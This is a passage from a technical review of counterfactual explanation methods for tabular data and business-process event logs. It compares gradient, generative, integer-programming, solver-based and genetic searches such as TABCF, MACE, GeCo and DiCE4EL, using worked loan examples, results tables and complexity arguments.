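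REVISE, as Panagiotou and colleagues describe it, applies gradient descent to the latent vector. It encodes the applicant's row as this vector, decodes the vector, and passes the result to the model. It computes the gradients of the prediction loss and the distance from the original row with respect to the latent vector, takes a small step, and repeats until the loss settles. A single step can change several features together. If people with permanent contracts in the training data usually have higher incomes, a step may raise income and change the contract type at the same time.

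This makes unrealistic combinations less likely, but it doesn't fix the slopes. The latent slope is a product of the decoder's slopes and the model's slopes, so it is zero if the model's slopes are all zero at the decoded row, as in the example with the contract and the guarantor. The decoder may also produce mixtures of categories, which then need rounding.

C-CHVAE searches by sampling instead of following a gradient, so the model being explained doesn't have to be differentiable. It draws points around the applicant's latent vector, decodes them and tests the results on that model. If none gets the desired output, it enlarges the region and tries again. This search can find two changes that work only together. C-CHVAE can also hold features such as age fixed by conditioning the generative model on them. But without a gradient to guide it, the search may need many samples to find a small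 region of valid counterfactuals in a latent space with many dimensions.

### A decoder that returns real categories

TABCF, by Panagiotou and colleagues, keeps gradient descent in the latent space but changes the decoder. A first layer turns every feature, numerical or categorical, into a vector of the same length. A transformer then learns how the features depend on one another. The decoder limits its numerical outputs to the range from 0 to 1 and applies straight-through Gumbel-softmax to the categorical ones.

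The model being explained always receives complete categories, while the soft vectors provide the gradient. This prevents the search from satisfying the loss with a mixture of categories that isn't a valid counterfactual. Small changes to a latent vector are kept even when the decoded category stays the same, which avoids the stalling caused by frequent rounding. However, the gradient is biased, and the same latent vector can decode to different categories because the decoder adds random noise.

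The search minimises

$$\max\bigl(0,\,1-\text{logit}(f(\text{Dec}(z)))\bigr)+\lVert x_0-\text{Dec}(z)\rVert_1+\lVert z_0-z\rVert_2$$

where $z$ is the latent vector, $z_0$ its starting value and $\text{Dec}(z)$ the decoded row. The distance terms keep the counterfactual close to the applicant in the table and in the latent space. Panagiotou and colleagues tried 25 combinations of weights for these two terms on the Adult data. Larger weights gave closer counterfactuals that changed fewer features, but fewer of the searches succeeded. The setting they chose gives both terms a weight of 1.

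The comparison described earlier between TABCF and other methods doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder, because TABCF differs from REVISE in its network, training and loss as well as in its handling of categories. Comparing TABCF with a version that uses ordinary rounding would show how much of the improvement comes from the straight-through step.

### Guiding a diffusion model

*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (preprint 2025, journal version February 2026) uses a diffusion model instead of an autoencoder. Diffusion adds noise to table rows in many steps. Each step changes numbers by a small random amount and has a small chance of replacing a category with one chosen at random, so after many steps all categories are equally likely. A neural network learns to reverse these steps and turn noise into realistic rows.

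To explain a decision, the program adds noise to the applicant's row and then removes it step by step, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the desired outcome. For numerical features, a distance term also pulls the result back towards the applicant. For categories, the program adds the classifier's slope to the logarithm of each probability:

$$\log \bar{\pi}_i+\lambda g_i$$

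Here $\bar{\pi}_i$ is the diffusion model's probability for category $i$, $g_i$ is the classifier's slope for that category, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the diffusion model gives probabilities of 0.6 for a temporary contract, 0.3 for a permanent one and 0.1 for self-employment, and the slopes are −1, 1 and 0. With $\lambda=1$, guidance changes the probabilities to 0.19, 0.72 and 0.09. Gumbel-softmax turns them into a soft vector for the next step, and at the end the program picks the category with the largest entry.

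The diffusion model makes unlikely categories hard to reach, which helps keep the row realistic. Using one gradient also avoids testing every combination at every step. But the classifier's gradient is still an estimate made at a soft vector, so it can be misleading in the same way as before.

The preprint compares the method with six others on four datasets. Validity is the share of counterfactuals that get the desired prediction. The last two columns measure how much category frequencies differ between the counterfactuals and real members of the target class, with 0 meaning no difference.

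| Dataset | Categorical features | Validity, diffusion | Validity, best other method | Category difference, diffusion | Category difference, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 1 | 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1 | 99% | 97% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Adult | 2 | 94% | 94% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Law school | 3 | 99% | 99% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The method has the highest validity only on Give Me Some Credit and ties on the other three datasets. Each dataset has at most three categorical features, so the test also provides little evidence about tables such as German Credit, where most of the 20 features are categorical.

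A method can also score badly on the measure of category frequencies because it makes the smallest change. On Lending Club, the only categorical feature is the length of the loan, 36 or 60 months, and a better credit score is often enough to change the decision. A method that looks for the smallest change should then leave the loan's length alone. If approved borrowers choose 36 months more often, its counterfactuals won't match their frequencies. Matching the target class makes the counterfactuals more typical as a group, but an individual applicant may have to change more than necessary.

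Results for the older methods depend heavily on the classifier and the encoding, as they did in the earlier benchmarks. On the Adult dataset, C-CHVAE reached a validity of 61 per cent in the preprint and 99 per cent in the study by Panagiotou and colleagues. A lead of a few percentage points in one study is therefore weak evidence that a method handles categories better.

### What the repairs cost

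A generative model needs training data and time. Panagiotou and colleagues trained theirs for 4,000 passes through as many as 30,000 rows per dataset. A lender can do this, but an applicant or regulator with access only to the classifier can't. After training, explanations can be fast. The diffusion method needed 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for 100 inputs, while the methods that search separately for each input needed 0.8 to 1.6 seconds. Its generative model doesn't depend on the classifier, so a lender can keep it when the classifier changes. FastDCFlow would need retraining because its training loss includes the classifier's predictions.

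All three approaches are weak on rare categories. Suppose 10 of 30,000 applicants are beekeepers. A decoder that turns every beekeeper into a farmer still gets the occupation right in 99.97 per cent of rows, so training does little to correct it. The search for a beekeeper's counterfactual then starts from a farmer, and the result may include a change of occupation even if a slightly higher income would have been enough. In the diffusion model, a category with a probability of 0.1 per cent needs a very strong slope to overtake one with 60 per cent.

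Numerical codes have a similar problem. If a category has two training rows and both have a good outcome, its target code is 1. A third row with a bad outcome would lower that code to 0.67 but would hardly change the code of a category with a thousand rows. Sumiya and Shouno warn that such fluctuations can lead to overfitting. A search for better outcomes would move toward the rare category because two cases happened to turn out well.

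Gumbel-softmax also needs a suitable temperature. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* tuned it between 0.1 and 5 for each dataset. On Lending Club, a temperature of 0.3 brought the category frequencies closest to those of the target class. At lower temperatures, the gradient no longer reached the categorical feature, and the search changed the decision mostly through the numerical features. Validity can stay high when this happens, so a user who checks only whether the decision changed may not notice that the search has stopped changing categories.

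None of these methods guarantees the nearest counterfactual. Turbal and colleagues prove that their problem has a single closest solution for a linear model, but the proof assumes that every feature can vary continuously. When features are categorical, ElliCE stops soon after a sample passes, so it may never try a closer combination. In a latent space, the point nearest to the applicant's vector may decode to a row that is further from the applicant's original row than another valid one.

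The published distances suggest that this can make a practical difference. On Lending Club, CounterNet and the diffusion model both reached 99 per cent validity, but CounterNet's average squared distance on numerical features was 0.35, compared with 0.59 for the diffusion model. CounterNet has an advantage, however, because it trains the classifier and the explanations together. In Sumiya and Shouno's tests on Bank Marketing, a genetic algorithm called GeCo improved the prediction in 98 per cent of cases and FastDCFlow in 97 per cent. GeCo's counterfactuals were closer, with an average distance of 2.0 compared with 2.8, but GeCo took 39 seconds per input and FastDCFlow about 9 milliseconds.

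## What does searching without gradients gain and cost?

A search without gradients considers only complete applications, so it never has to score an impossible value such as a half-permanent contract or round its result at the end. Zero or misleading gradients can't stop it, and some versions can prove that no closer counterfactual exists. But all versions give up the hint that a gradient provides, with little computation, about which of many features to change.

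### An integer program for linear models

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) replaces gradient descent with an integer program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. It requires a linear model, such as a logistic regression. The program minimises the weighted distance from the original input, with the desired decision as a fixed constraint. Wachter's method instead needs a large $\lambda$ to enforce the decision, and Russell points out that this turns the loss into a deep, narrow valley that is hard to optimise.

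His main example is HELOC, the credit data from the scoring company FICO. Some of the numbers in its columns are codes. The column for months since an applicant last missed a payment can contain 7 or 8, but also −7 for "condition not met", for instance because there was no missed payment, or −9 for no credit bureau record. A search that treats the column as an ordinary number would count a move from code −7 to code −8 as a change of one month.

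Russell splits such a feature into a number $c$ and a 0-or-1 indicator for each code, $d_1,\dots,d_k$. Another indicator, $d_c$, is 1 when the feature has an ordinary value. He calls the region defined by the following constraints a "mixed polytope":

$$d_1+\dots+d_k+d_c=1,\qquad c=F-l+u$$

$$0\le l\le (F-L)\,d_c,\qquad 0\le u\le (U-F)\,d_c$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest ordinary values, $F$ is a fixed value between them, and $l$ and $u$ measure how far $c$ lies below or above $F$. (The printed version has $L-F$ in the first bound, which would be negative.) If the applicant has never missed a payment, the indicator for that code is 1 and $d_c$ is 0, so $l$ and $u$ must be 0 and $c$ stays at $F$. The program therefore can't propose an applicant who has never missed a payment and also missed one seven months ago.

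These constraints alone still allow fractions. For the contract feature, they permit every point on the line from (1, 0), temporary, to (0, 1), permanent. Without the approval requirement, a linear objective would have a minimum at one end of this line, and both ends are real contracts. With the earlier logit of $-d_1+5d_2$, approval at a logit of 0 requires $d_2$ to be at least one sixth. The closest permitted point to the temporary contract is then (5/6, 1/6), so a solver that accepts fractions would return a contract that is one sixth permanent.

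Russell therefore requires every indicator to be 0 or 1. Solvers for such problems usually start with the fractional answer and split the problem into two branches. Setting $d_2$ to 0 in one branch leaves the application refused, while setting it to 1 in the other gives a permanent contract and approval. With many features the solver keeps splitting, but it can drop a branch once the closest fractional answer in that branch is further away than a real counterfactual it has already found. The final answer is the closest real row under the chosen distance.

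Russell estimates that fixing each discrete state in turn, as Wachter and colleagues did with race, would take about four million runs on HELOC. His program instead handles codes and numbers together. For example, to get a good rating, one applicant with a bad rating would have needed the code −7 instead of a missed payment one month ago, and a most recent credit inquiry 24 months ago instead of 0.

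To produce several counterfactuals, the program forbids changes it has already used and solves again. On the law school data, it found three changes that would each move a white student's prediction from above average to below average: a lower entrance exam score, a lower grade-point average, or being black. The last of these exposed a bias that a single explanation could miss.

### The model as a logical formula

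*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) extended exact search to decision trees, random forests and neural networks. Its method, MACE, translates the model into a logical formula and uses a general-purpose solver to check whether any input satisfies it.

Take the earlier network that approves a loan only if the applicant has both a permanent contract ($a=1$) and a guarantor ($b=1$):

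$$\text{logit}=-1+3\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

MACE introduces one variable for the sum, $z=a+b-1$, and another, $h$, for the output of the unit. It then writes the unit as the statement "either $z\ge 0$ and $h=z$, or $z<0$ and $h=0$". Further statements require $a$ and $b$ to be 0 or 1, the logit $-1+3h$ to be at least 0, and the distance from the applicant to be at most $\delta$. The solver returns an input that satisfies all of these or proves that none exists. It doesn't use slopes, so the zero slopes at the applicant's values don't affect the search.

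To find the nearest counterfactual, MACE repeatedly halves the range in which its distance can lie. Suppose the application has ten features, and the distance is the share of them that changes:

1. With $\delta=0.5$, the solver finds a counterfactual.
2. With $\delta=0.25$, it finds one that changes two features, the contract and the guarantor.
3. With $\delta=0.125$, it proves that none exists.
4. With $\delta=0.1875$, it again proves that none exists.

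The nearest counterfactual must therefore be more than 0.1875 and at most 0.25 away. Changing two of ten features gives a distance of 0.2, the only possible value in that range, so the search can stop. When numeric features can change by any amount, MACE stops once the range is narrower than a chosen tolerance. The counterfactual it returns is farther away than the nearest one by at most that tolerance. A tolerance of 0.001 takes 10 solver calls, and 0.00001 takes 17.

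Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 unfavourable predictions for each model and dataset. MACE found a counterfactual for every one, which the method guarantees if one exists and the solver has enough time. They also ran Actionable Recourse, an integer-programming method for linear models, which succeeded on only 18 per cent of the Adult inputs when the distance was the sum of the changes. Its published software had no constraint preventing several categories of one feature from being active together, so they had to round its answers to the largest entry, as DiCE does. An exact solver can therefore have the same rounding problem as gradient descent if its constraints don't describe the encoding.

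MACE is slow on neural networks. These are average times per explanation for the same distance and a tolerance of 0.001:

| Model | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4 seconds | 11 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Decision tree | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Random forest | 56 seconds | 41 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Neural network | 9.5 hours | 55 minutes | 3 minutes |

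The neural network had only two hidden layers of ten units each. Every unit adds an "either-or" to the formula, so 20 units can produce about a million combinations. The solver can rule out many of them together, but the worst case doubles with each extra unit. Karimi and colleagues give a maximum of three hours for neural networks in their text, but their results show an average of 9.5 hours.

Adding a rule to MACE only takes another statement in the formula. For a random forest on the Adult data, 20 per cent of the nearest counterfactuals changed the person's age. When Karimi and colleagues forbade this, MACE still found counterfactuals for all these people, but they were on average twice as far away. Because MACE finds nearly the closest counterfactual in both cases, the extra distance is due to the rule rather than a weakness of the search. The study didn't include a gradient method,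 so it doesn't show how much further away DiCE's counterfactuals would have been.

### Genetic search

Genetic algorithms work on table rows much as they do on traces, and they need only the model's predictions. Their three operations are mutation (random changes), crossover (combining two rows) and selection (keeping the best candidates).

Suppose an applicant earns £30,000, has a temporary contract and has no guarantor. Let the logit be

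$$-1+3ab+0.5\,(\text{income}-3)$$

with income in units of £10,000 and approval from a logit of 0. A changed category adds 1 to the distance, and so does a £10,000 change in income. Selection keeps three candidates. It ranks approved ones first, by distance, and refused ones after them, by score and then by distance.

| Candidate | Origin | Income | Contract | Guarantor | Logit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
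| 1 | mutation | £30,000 | permanent | no | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | mutation | £30,000 | temporary | yes | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | mutation | £38,000 | temporary | no | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | mutation | £26,000 | temporary | no | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | crossover of 1 and 2 | £30,000 | permanent | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | crossover of 1 and 3 | £38,000 | permanent | no | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | mutation of 3 | £52,000 | temporary | no | 0.1 | 2.2 |

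The first four rows are mutations of the applicant's record, and selection drops candidate 4. The next generation adds candidates 5, 6 and 7. Selection then keeps 5 and 7, which are approved, and 3, the best of the refused candidates. Crossover has combined two changes that only work together, where gradient descent had no slope to follow.

This depended on both halves of the solution surviving the first selection. Candidates 1 and 2 score no better than the original application, so a stricter selection would have dropped them, and a single mutation would then have had to change both features. A larger population makes losing such candidates less likely but requires more predictions. Numbers are also harder to fine-tune by chance. Candidate 7 raises income to £52,000 when £50,000 would have been enough, and only another lucky mutation would correct that.

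*GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021) adapts this kind of search to find counterfactuals with few changes. It starts from the applicant's own row and prioritizes candidates that differ from it in few features. It stops when the best $k$ candidates all get the desired decision and none of them came from the latest generation. If users group related features, such as education and income, GeCo uses only combinations of their values that occur in the data. Users can also write rules, for example that a higher degree must add more than four years to the applicant's age.

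GeCo has to test thousands of candidates, so Schleich and Zhang reduced the computation each test requires. GeCo stores only the values that differ from the applicant's and simplifies the model by treating the unchanged features as constants. If only age varies, for instance, a decision tree may shrink to one or two checks of age. These measures made GeCo up to five times faster, and Schleich and Zhang describe it as fast enough for interactive use. It ran much more slowly in Sumiya and Shouno's test, so this probably depends on the model and setup.

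Ranking candidates also means deciding how much weight to give a better prediction compared with a smaller change. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2021) presents ProCE, a method that avoids setting these weights by preferring candidates that no other candidate beats on every goal. In the table above, with score and distance as the goals, these are candidates 3, 4 and 5. Candidate 7 drops out because candidate 5 has both a higher score and a smaller distance. ProCE also measures how close each candidate is to examples of the desired class and whether it fits estimated causal relations between features.

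In tests of ProCE, which uses a genetic search, Wachter's method reached the desired class for around 90 per cent of inputs, and the other methods did better. Categorical features can't be the main reason, because the result was similar on all four datasets and two of them contain only numerical features. On the Adult dataset, 96 per cent of ProCE's counterfactuals satisfied rules such as age not decreasing, compared with 70 per cent for Wachter's method. This difference can't be attributed to the genetic search alone, because ProCE's objective, unlike Wachter's, includes causal relations.

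A search that avoids gradients can still produce values that don't correspond to any real category. ProCE's published algorithm draws its first candidates from a normal distribution, but the experiments encode categories as whole numbers. The published steps don't convert these draws to whole numbers, although the program may well do so.

### Random rows and real people

DiCE offers three alternatives to gradient descent: random sampling, genetic search and retrieval of nearby training rows. Its documentation applies all three to a random forest trained on the Adult data. One of its examples is a 27-year-old single man with a blue-collar job and a low predicted income.

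Random sampling took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per person, but its suggestions for this man were often far from his situation. One was to be 85 with an associate's degree. With another random seed, all four suggestions had that degree and ages between 61 and 87. According to the documentation, random sampling changes more features than DiCE's other method, and this gets worse as users request more counterfactuals. In one run, random sampling also returned a record for him whose prediction had not changed, so users should check the results with the model.

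The genetic algorithm took about one to four seconds per person. Three of its first four suggestions kept the man's age at 27, and the other lowered it to 26. All four listed him as married and more educated. In preliminary tests for *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, the genetic version performed substantially better than the other two.

Retrieval finds the closest training rows that have the desired outcome. DiCE stores the rows with that outcome in a k-d tree, a data structure that finds nearby points without comparing every row, and took about 0.7 seconds per person. The counterfactuals are realistic because each one describes a real person. For the 27-year-old, the closest were married people aged 26 to 28 with more education.

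However, the training data may not contain anyone close enough. When the user limited age to between 30 and 50 and working hours to between 40 and 60, DiCE found no counterfactual for this man. The Adult dataset probably contains many well-paid people who meet these limits, so DiCE may have checked only a few close rows.

Karimi and colleagues measured how much closer MACE's counterfactuals are to the original input than those found by retrieving the nearest suitable training row. For neural networks, MACE's were on average 93 per cent closer on Adult and 96 per cent closer on Credit, but only 3 per cent closer on COMPAS, again using the sum of the changes. COMPAS has about 5,300 rows but only five features, so the data usually include a very similar person with the other prediction. In a table with more features, the nearest real person tends to differ in many ways that are irrelevant to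 the decision. For the random forest on Adult, 92 per cent of the retrieved rows had a different age, compared with 20 per cent of MACE's counterfactuals.

### DISCOVER against a gradient solver

Most of these studies change the objective as well as the search, which makes it hard to tell what gradients contributed. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison because it keeps the objective of an earlier gradient-based method, Distributional Counterfactual Explanations (DCE), and replaces only the search. Both methods change a group of records so that the model's predictions for the group match a target distribution, while keeping the group close to the original.

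Gu and colleagues argue that gradients can be unstable, noisy or misleading on mixed data even when the model is differentiable. DCE also moves all records together, although a few of them may account for most of the remaining distance. DISCOVER finds the records that contribute most to that distance, generates several edited versions of the group, and keeps the best one. Because the unchanged group is always among the options, no step can make the result worse under the current weighting of the two goals.

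DISCOVER still guides its proposals with the gradient of the distance between the edited and original groups, but it doesn't use the model's gradient. To propose a new category, it represents each category as a vector, takes a random step guided by this gradient, and favours categories near the point it reaches. But the vectors are random and fixed, so two categories can be neighbours by chance, and the step may work mostly as a random choice of category.

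The table compares the two methods on models with gradients, a support vector machine and a neural network. Lower is better in every column.

| Dataset | Distance from original group: DCE | DISCOVER | Distance from target predictions: DCE | DISCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.158 | 0.147 |
| HELOC | 0.120 | 0.014 | 0.138 | 0.190 |
| German Credit | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.521 | 0.103 |

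On German Credit, which has the most categorical features of the three datasets, the gradient solver kept the group close to the original but left the predictions far from the target. This would be consistent with a search that can't change categorical values. On HELOC, where the columns are numerical, the solver came closer to the target than DISCOVER did. Three datasets are too few to confirm this pattern, and the averages cover only two models and have wide error ranges.

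Even DISCOVER's small lead on COMPAS is uncertain. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues report the COMPAS results separately for each model, and neither method does better on both measures for either model. DISCOVER's clearest advantage is that it also works with random forests and other tree ensembles, where DCE can't run. With one such model, DISCOVER took about a minute to edit a group of 50 records and more than eight minutes to edit a group of 200.

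### Why the problem stays hard

Even a search that never needs rounding has to choose which features to change. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to determine whether changing at most $k$ entries of a binary input vector can reverse a model's decision.

Finding the fewest changes that flip a decision is easy for a linear model. Suppose the logit is −3 and changing single entries would raise it by 2, 1.5 and 0.4. The two largest changes together bring it to 0.5, which flips the decision, and no single change is enough. Decision trees are also easy, because a program can work upwards from the leaves to find the fewest changes that lead to a different decision. If changes have different weights, as in Russell's distance, even the linear case becomes a form of the knapsack problem, which is hard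 in the worst case but often quick to solve in practice.

For neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete. Their proof uses vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network of links so that every link touches a chosen point. NP-completeness means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but a method that solved every case in polynomial time would prove P = NP, which most researchers believe is false.

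A loan application can show the connection. Suppose a lender has three requirements:

- A passport or a driving licence proves identity.
- A payslip or a tax return proves income.
- A driving licence or a tax return proves address.

Let $x_i$ be 1 if the applicant submits document $i$. A network can express these rules as

$$\text{logit}=-\sum_{(i,j)}\max(0,\,1-x_i-x_j)$$

with one term for each requirement and approval at 0. The documents are the points and the requirements are the links. An applicant who has submitted nothing scores −3, and her nearest counterfactual is the smallest set of documents that meets every requirement. Here the licence and the tax return are enough. With hundreds of documents and requirements, finding the smallest set can take an impractical amount of time.

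A relaxed gradient search could satisfy this network by setting all four entries to 0.5, since each pair then adds up to 1. A search over complete documents avoids that false solution but still has to find the right set.

Accepting a counterfactual that is only roughly the nearest doesn't always make the search easier. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove that in several settings even approximate solutions are hard to find, under standard assumptions. One reason is that a ReLU network can represent any logical formula, as Barceló and colleagues also showed. Finding any counterfactual for such a network, however distant, can mean finding values that make the formula true, which is NP-complete. Artelt and colleagues also note that common gradient and evolutionary methods usually can't guarantee the best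 solution.

These results describe the worst case, but many real explanations need only a few changes. With the eight categorical features in Alibi's example, there are 45 ways to change one category, 855 ways to change two and 8,919 ways to change three. A program can test all 9,819 combinations and, if none works, prove that no counterfactual exists with up to three changed categories and the numerical features held fixed. Testing all 1.5 million combinations would take about 150 times as many predictions. The number of tests still grows quickly with each additional change, and Barceló and colleagues found evidence that deeper networks make the problem harder even when the number of changes is small.

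### When are gradients cheaper?

The searches differ in what access to the model they need. The times below come from different computers, models and datasets, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Search | What it needs from the model | Typical work per explanation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE's gradient descent | slopes | 500 to 5,000 steps | none |
| Russell's integer program | weights of a linear model | one solver run per counterfactual | nearest valid row |
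| MACE | the complete model | 10 solver calls at a tolerance of 0.001, taking 0.3 seconds to 9.5 hours | nearest valid row, within the tolerance |
| Genetic algorithm | predictions | often thousands of predictions, taking 1 to 4 seconds in DiCE | none |
| Random sampling | predictions | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds in DiCE | none |
| Nearest training row | predictions or recorded outcomes | 0.7 seconds in DiCE | nearest suitable row in the data, if the search is exact |

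Gradient descent isn't an option if a lender's model is a random forest or is available only through a service that returns predictions. With a linear model, an integer program is usually the better choice because it can guarantee finding the nearest valid row. For a neural network, the choice depends on the number and type of features.

Gradients save the most computation when there are many possible changes, because a backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as a prediction, however many columns it covers. They save little in Alibi's example, where a program can test all 45 single category changes in one batch. For the hospital traces with 455,000 columns, testing every replacement of a single event would take hundreds of thousands of predictions. The gradients may be wrong, but a search can still use them to choose which replacements to test first.

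Gradients are also efficient for adjusting numbers. In the first loan example, three steps were enough to raise income past the approval threshold, while a genetic algorithm has to reach a suitable income by chance. A program can therefore use gradient descent only for the numbers and run a separate search for each choice of categories, as Wachter and colleagues did with race. If at most one category can change, Alibi's example needs 46 gradient searches, one for the original categories and one for each alternative.

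## How are counterfactuals generated for event sequences?

When researchers tried DiCE on a bank's event log in 2021, they reported that it found no counterfactuals. They then developed DiCE4EL (DiCE for Event Logs), which adds knowledge of past cases to DiCE's gradient search. Most later methods also depend on past cases or written rules, and several don't use gradients.

### DiCE4EL on a bank's loan log

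DiCE4EL trains a model on BPIC 2012, a log of loan applications at a Dutch bank, to predict the next event in an unfinished case. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier events, processes the activities and the employees who performed them. A second network processes the requested loan amount. Together they predicted the next activity correctly 82 per cent of the time. If the model predicts something other than a chosen milestone, such as acceptance of the application, a user can ask what would have made it predict the milestone.

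DiCE4EL's search minimises a combination of four losses:

- The class loss is a hinge loss, as in DiCE. It falls as the model moves towards predicting the milestone.
- The distance loss is the Euclidean distance to the original case, with categories treated as numbers.
- The category loss keeps the sum of each category's columns the same as in the original. Like DiCE's penalty, it accepts mixtures.
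- The scenario loss measures how closely the candidate resembles traces in the training data.

The search repeats until the model predicts the milestone. In one example, the model predicted a third "complete request" in a row for a $15,500 application. The developers asked how the application could have reached acceptance instead, with the amount held fixed. The numbers in brackets identify employees.

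| Event | Original | Counterfactual 1 | Counterfactual 2 | Counterfactual 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | submitted (112) | submitted (112) | submitted (112) | submitted (112) |
| 2 | partly submitted (112) | partly submitted (112) | partly submitted (112) | partly submitted (112) |
| 3 | pre-accepted (112) | pre-accepted (112) | pre-accepted (10910) | pre-accepted (10910) |
| 4 | complete request (11180) | **accepted** (10931) | complete request (10912) | handle leads (10910) |
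| 5 | complete request (11201) | | **accepted** (10912) | **accepted** (10932) |

The developers concluded that all their counterfactuals made the fewest possible changes, but that can't be true of all three of these. If adding, removing or replacing a whole event counts as one edit, the first counterfactual needs two edits before the milestone and the other two need three each.

When the amount could also vary, one result had the same first three events and employees as counterfactual 1, but an amount of $8,750. The developers took this to mean that a smaller loan would have gone straight to acceptance. But counterfactual 1 reaches acceptance with the full $15,500, so the smaller amount was unnecessary.

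In the developers' tests of DiCE4EL, the average edit distance was 5.4 for activities and 8.3 for employees. They took these figures as a sign that the method had found the closest counterfactuals, but an average can't show that without the true minimum from an exact search to compare it with.

The failure of the original DiCE is also hard to interpret. The developers attribute it to the endless loop between small steps and rounding, but DiCE's published code avoids that loop by default, and they don't report the settings they used. Elsewhere they say that DiCE usually finds either nothing or counterfactuals that make no sense for the process, so it may have returned some counterfactuals. Variable length probably didn't cause the failure in the example above, because if padding goes at the end, a search could reach counterfactual 1 by turning the last two events into padding, without moving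 any others.

### How much of DiCE4EL is gradient search?

Descriptions of DiCE4EL differ. Buliga and colleagues describe it as DiCE's gradient search with an added feasibility term. According to *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes*, which two of DiCE4EL's developers co-wrote, DiCE4EL first uses the milestone to select candidates from the recorded data and then adjusts them by gradient descent.

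The examples fit the second description better. The model predicts an activity but no employee, yet every counterfactual in the table includes the number of the employee who accepts the application. Those numbers probably come from recorded cases.

Starting from a recorded case would also make the rounding problem much less harmful. When the gradient steps are too small, rounding restores the starting case. That case has the wrong prediction if DiCE starts from the user's own case, but it is already a usable answer if DiCE4EL starts from a case that reached the milestone. The gradient steps in DiCE4EL might then contribute very little.

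DiCE4EL's developers compared it only with DiCE. They checked whether its results made sense using a map of the process drawn from the same log, but any recorded case would pass that check. A comparison with plain retrieval, which returns the nearest recorded case that reached the milestone, would show how much DiCE4EL adds.

The paper also doesn't report how many cases were tested. With one log, one model and an unknown number of cases, the experiment shows that DiCE can fail on event data, but not how often.

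### Keeping the sequence whole

LORELEY avoids impossible orders of events by never editing a sequence. Researchers at the University of Duisburg-Essen developed it to explain predictions about business processes, adapting LORE, an earlier method for tabular data. A genetic algorithm creates artificial cases similar to the one being explained, and the prediction model labels them. LORELEY then fits a decision tree to these labels and looks for the conditions that separate the original case from cases with a different predicted outcome.

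Suppose Bob, the loan applicant from earlier, asked for €15,000. For his sequence of events, the tree might predict a rejection if the amount is above €12,000 and a loan offer otherwise. The counterfactual is then the same sequence with an amount of €12,000. Because the tree only approximates the model, the program should test this counterfactual on the model itself.

LORELEY treats the complete sequence as a single categorical value. Its genetic algorithm can exchange one sequence for another, but it can't delete Bob's reminder from the middle of one. It never creates a sequence that isn't in the log, as Hundogan and colleagues point out. This matters little for the traffic fine log, which has few different sequences, but it is a serious limitation for the loan application log, where sequences are varied.

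Treating sequences as single values also hides what they have in common. The decision tree treats Bob's trace with the reminder and the same trace without it as two unrelated labels. Even if reminders lead to rejections in hundreds of different sequences, the tree can't express this as one condition.

### Evolving new sequences

CREATED, the method by Hundogan and colleagues, creates new sequences with a genetic algorithm, which ranks them by a viability score. The score is the sum of four parts, each between 0 and 1: similarity to the original, sparsity, the change in the model's prediction, and feasibility.

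A Markov model measures feasibility, using the log to estimate how often each activity directly follows another. Suppose that after "create application" 60 per cent of customers provide missing information and 40 per cent receive a reminder. After a reminder, 80 per cent provide the information, and 90 per cent of those who provide it then review their application. Bob's trace, which includes the reminder, has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.29. Without the reminder, the probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The full model also multiplies by the probability of each event's attributes.

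A Markov model of this kind can't detect a conflict between events that are far apart. The estate agency described earlier must use the same means of communication throughout a negotiation. If half its customers get phone calls and half get text messages, the model assigns equal probability to a call and a text after an offer. A trace that begins with a phone call and ends with a text message therefore gets the same probability as one with two phone calls.

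The probability also shrinks with every event. If each of the 24 transitions in a 25-event trace has a probability of 0.8, the product is about 0.005. Replacing one transition with an impossible one lowers feasibility to 0, but this reduces the total score, which ranges from 0 to 4, by only about 0.005, so a slightly better similarity score would outweigh it. Hundogan and colleagues acknowledge that feasibility tends to be lower than the other parts of the score and depends heavily on trace length. One of their selection methods reduces the problem by ranking candidates on each part separately.

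Of the 135 versions of the genetic algorithm tried on four cases, the best three all started from recorded traces. A second experiment compared these versions with randomly generated traces, traces sampled from the Markov model, and traces picked at random from the log. The evolved traces had the highest viability on every dataset, and on six of the nine they beat the recorded traces by at least 0.15 points. The gain is modest, particularly since the genetic algorithm optimises the same score that the test uses.

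Some of the prediction models were also too weak to explain. On one version of the sepsis log, the model had a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.5, the same as a model that predicts one outcome for every case in a balanced test. Such a model may have no counterfactuals. Viability can still be high, because it increases with the score for the desired outcome even if the predicted outcome stays the same.

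Hundogan and colleagues compared CREATED with DiCE4EL on a single cancelled loan application. The two counterfactuals are very similar. Both remove the events that record the cancellation and end with "offer accepted", which nearly amounts to changing the outcome itself. Hundogan and colleagues leave expert evaluation to future work.

### Gradient descent in a latent space of traces

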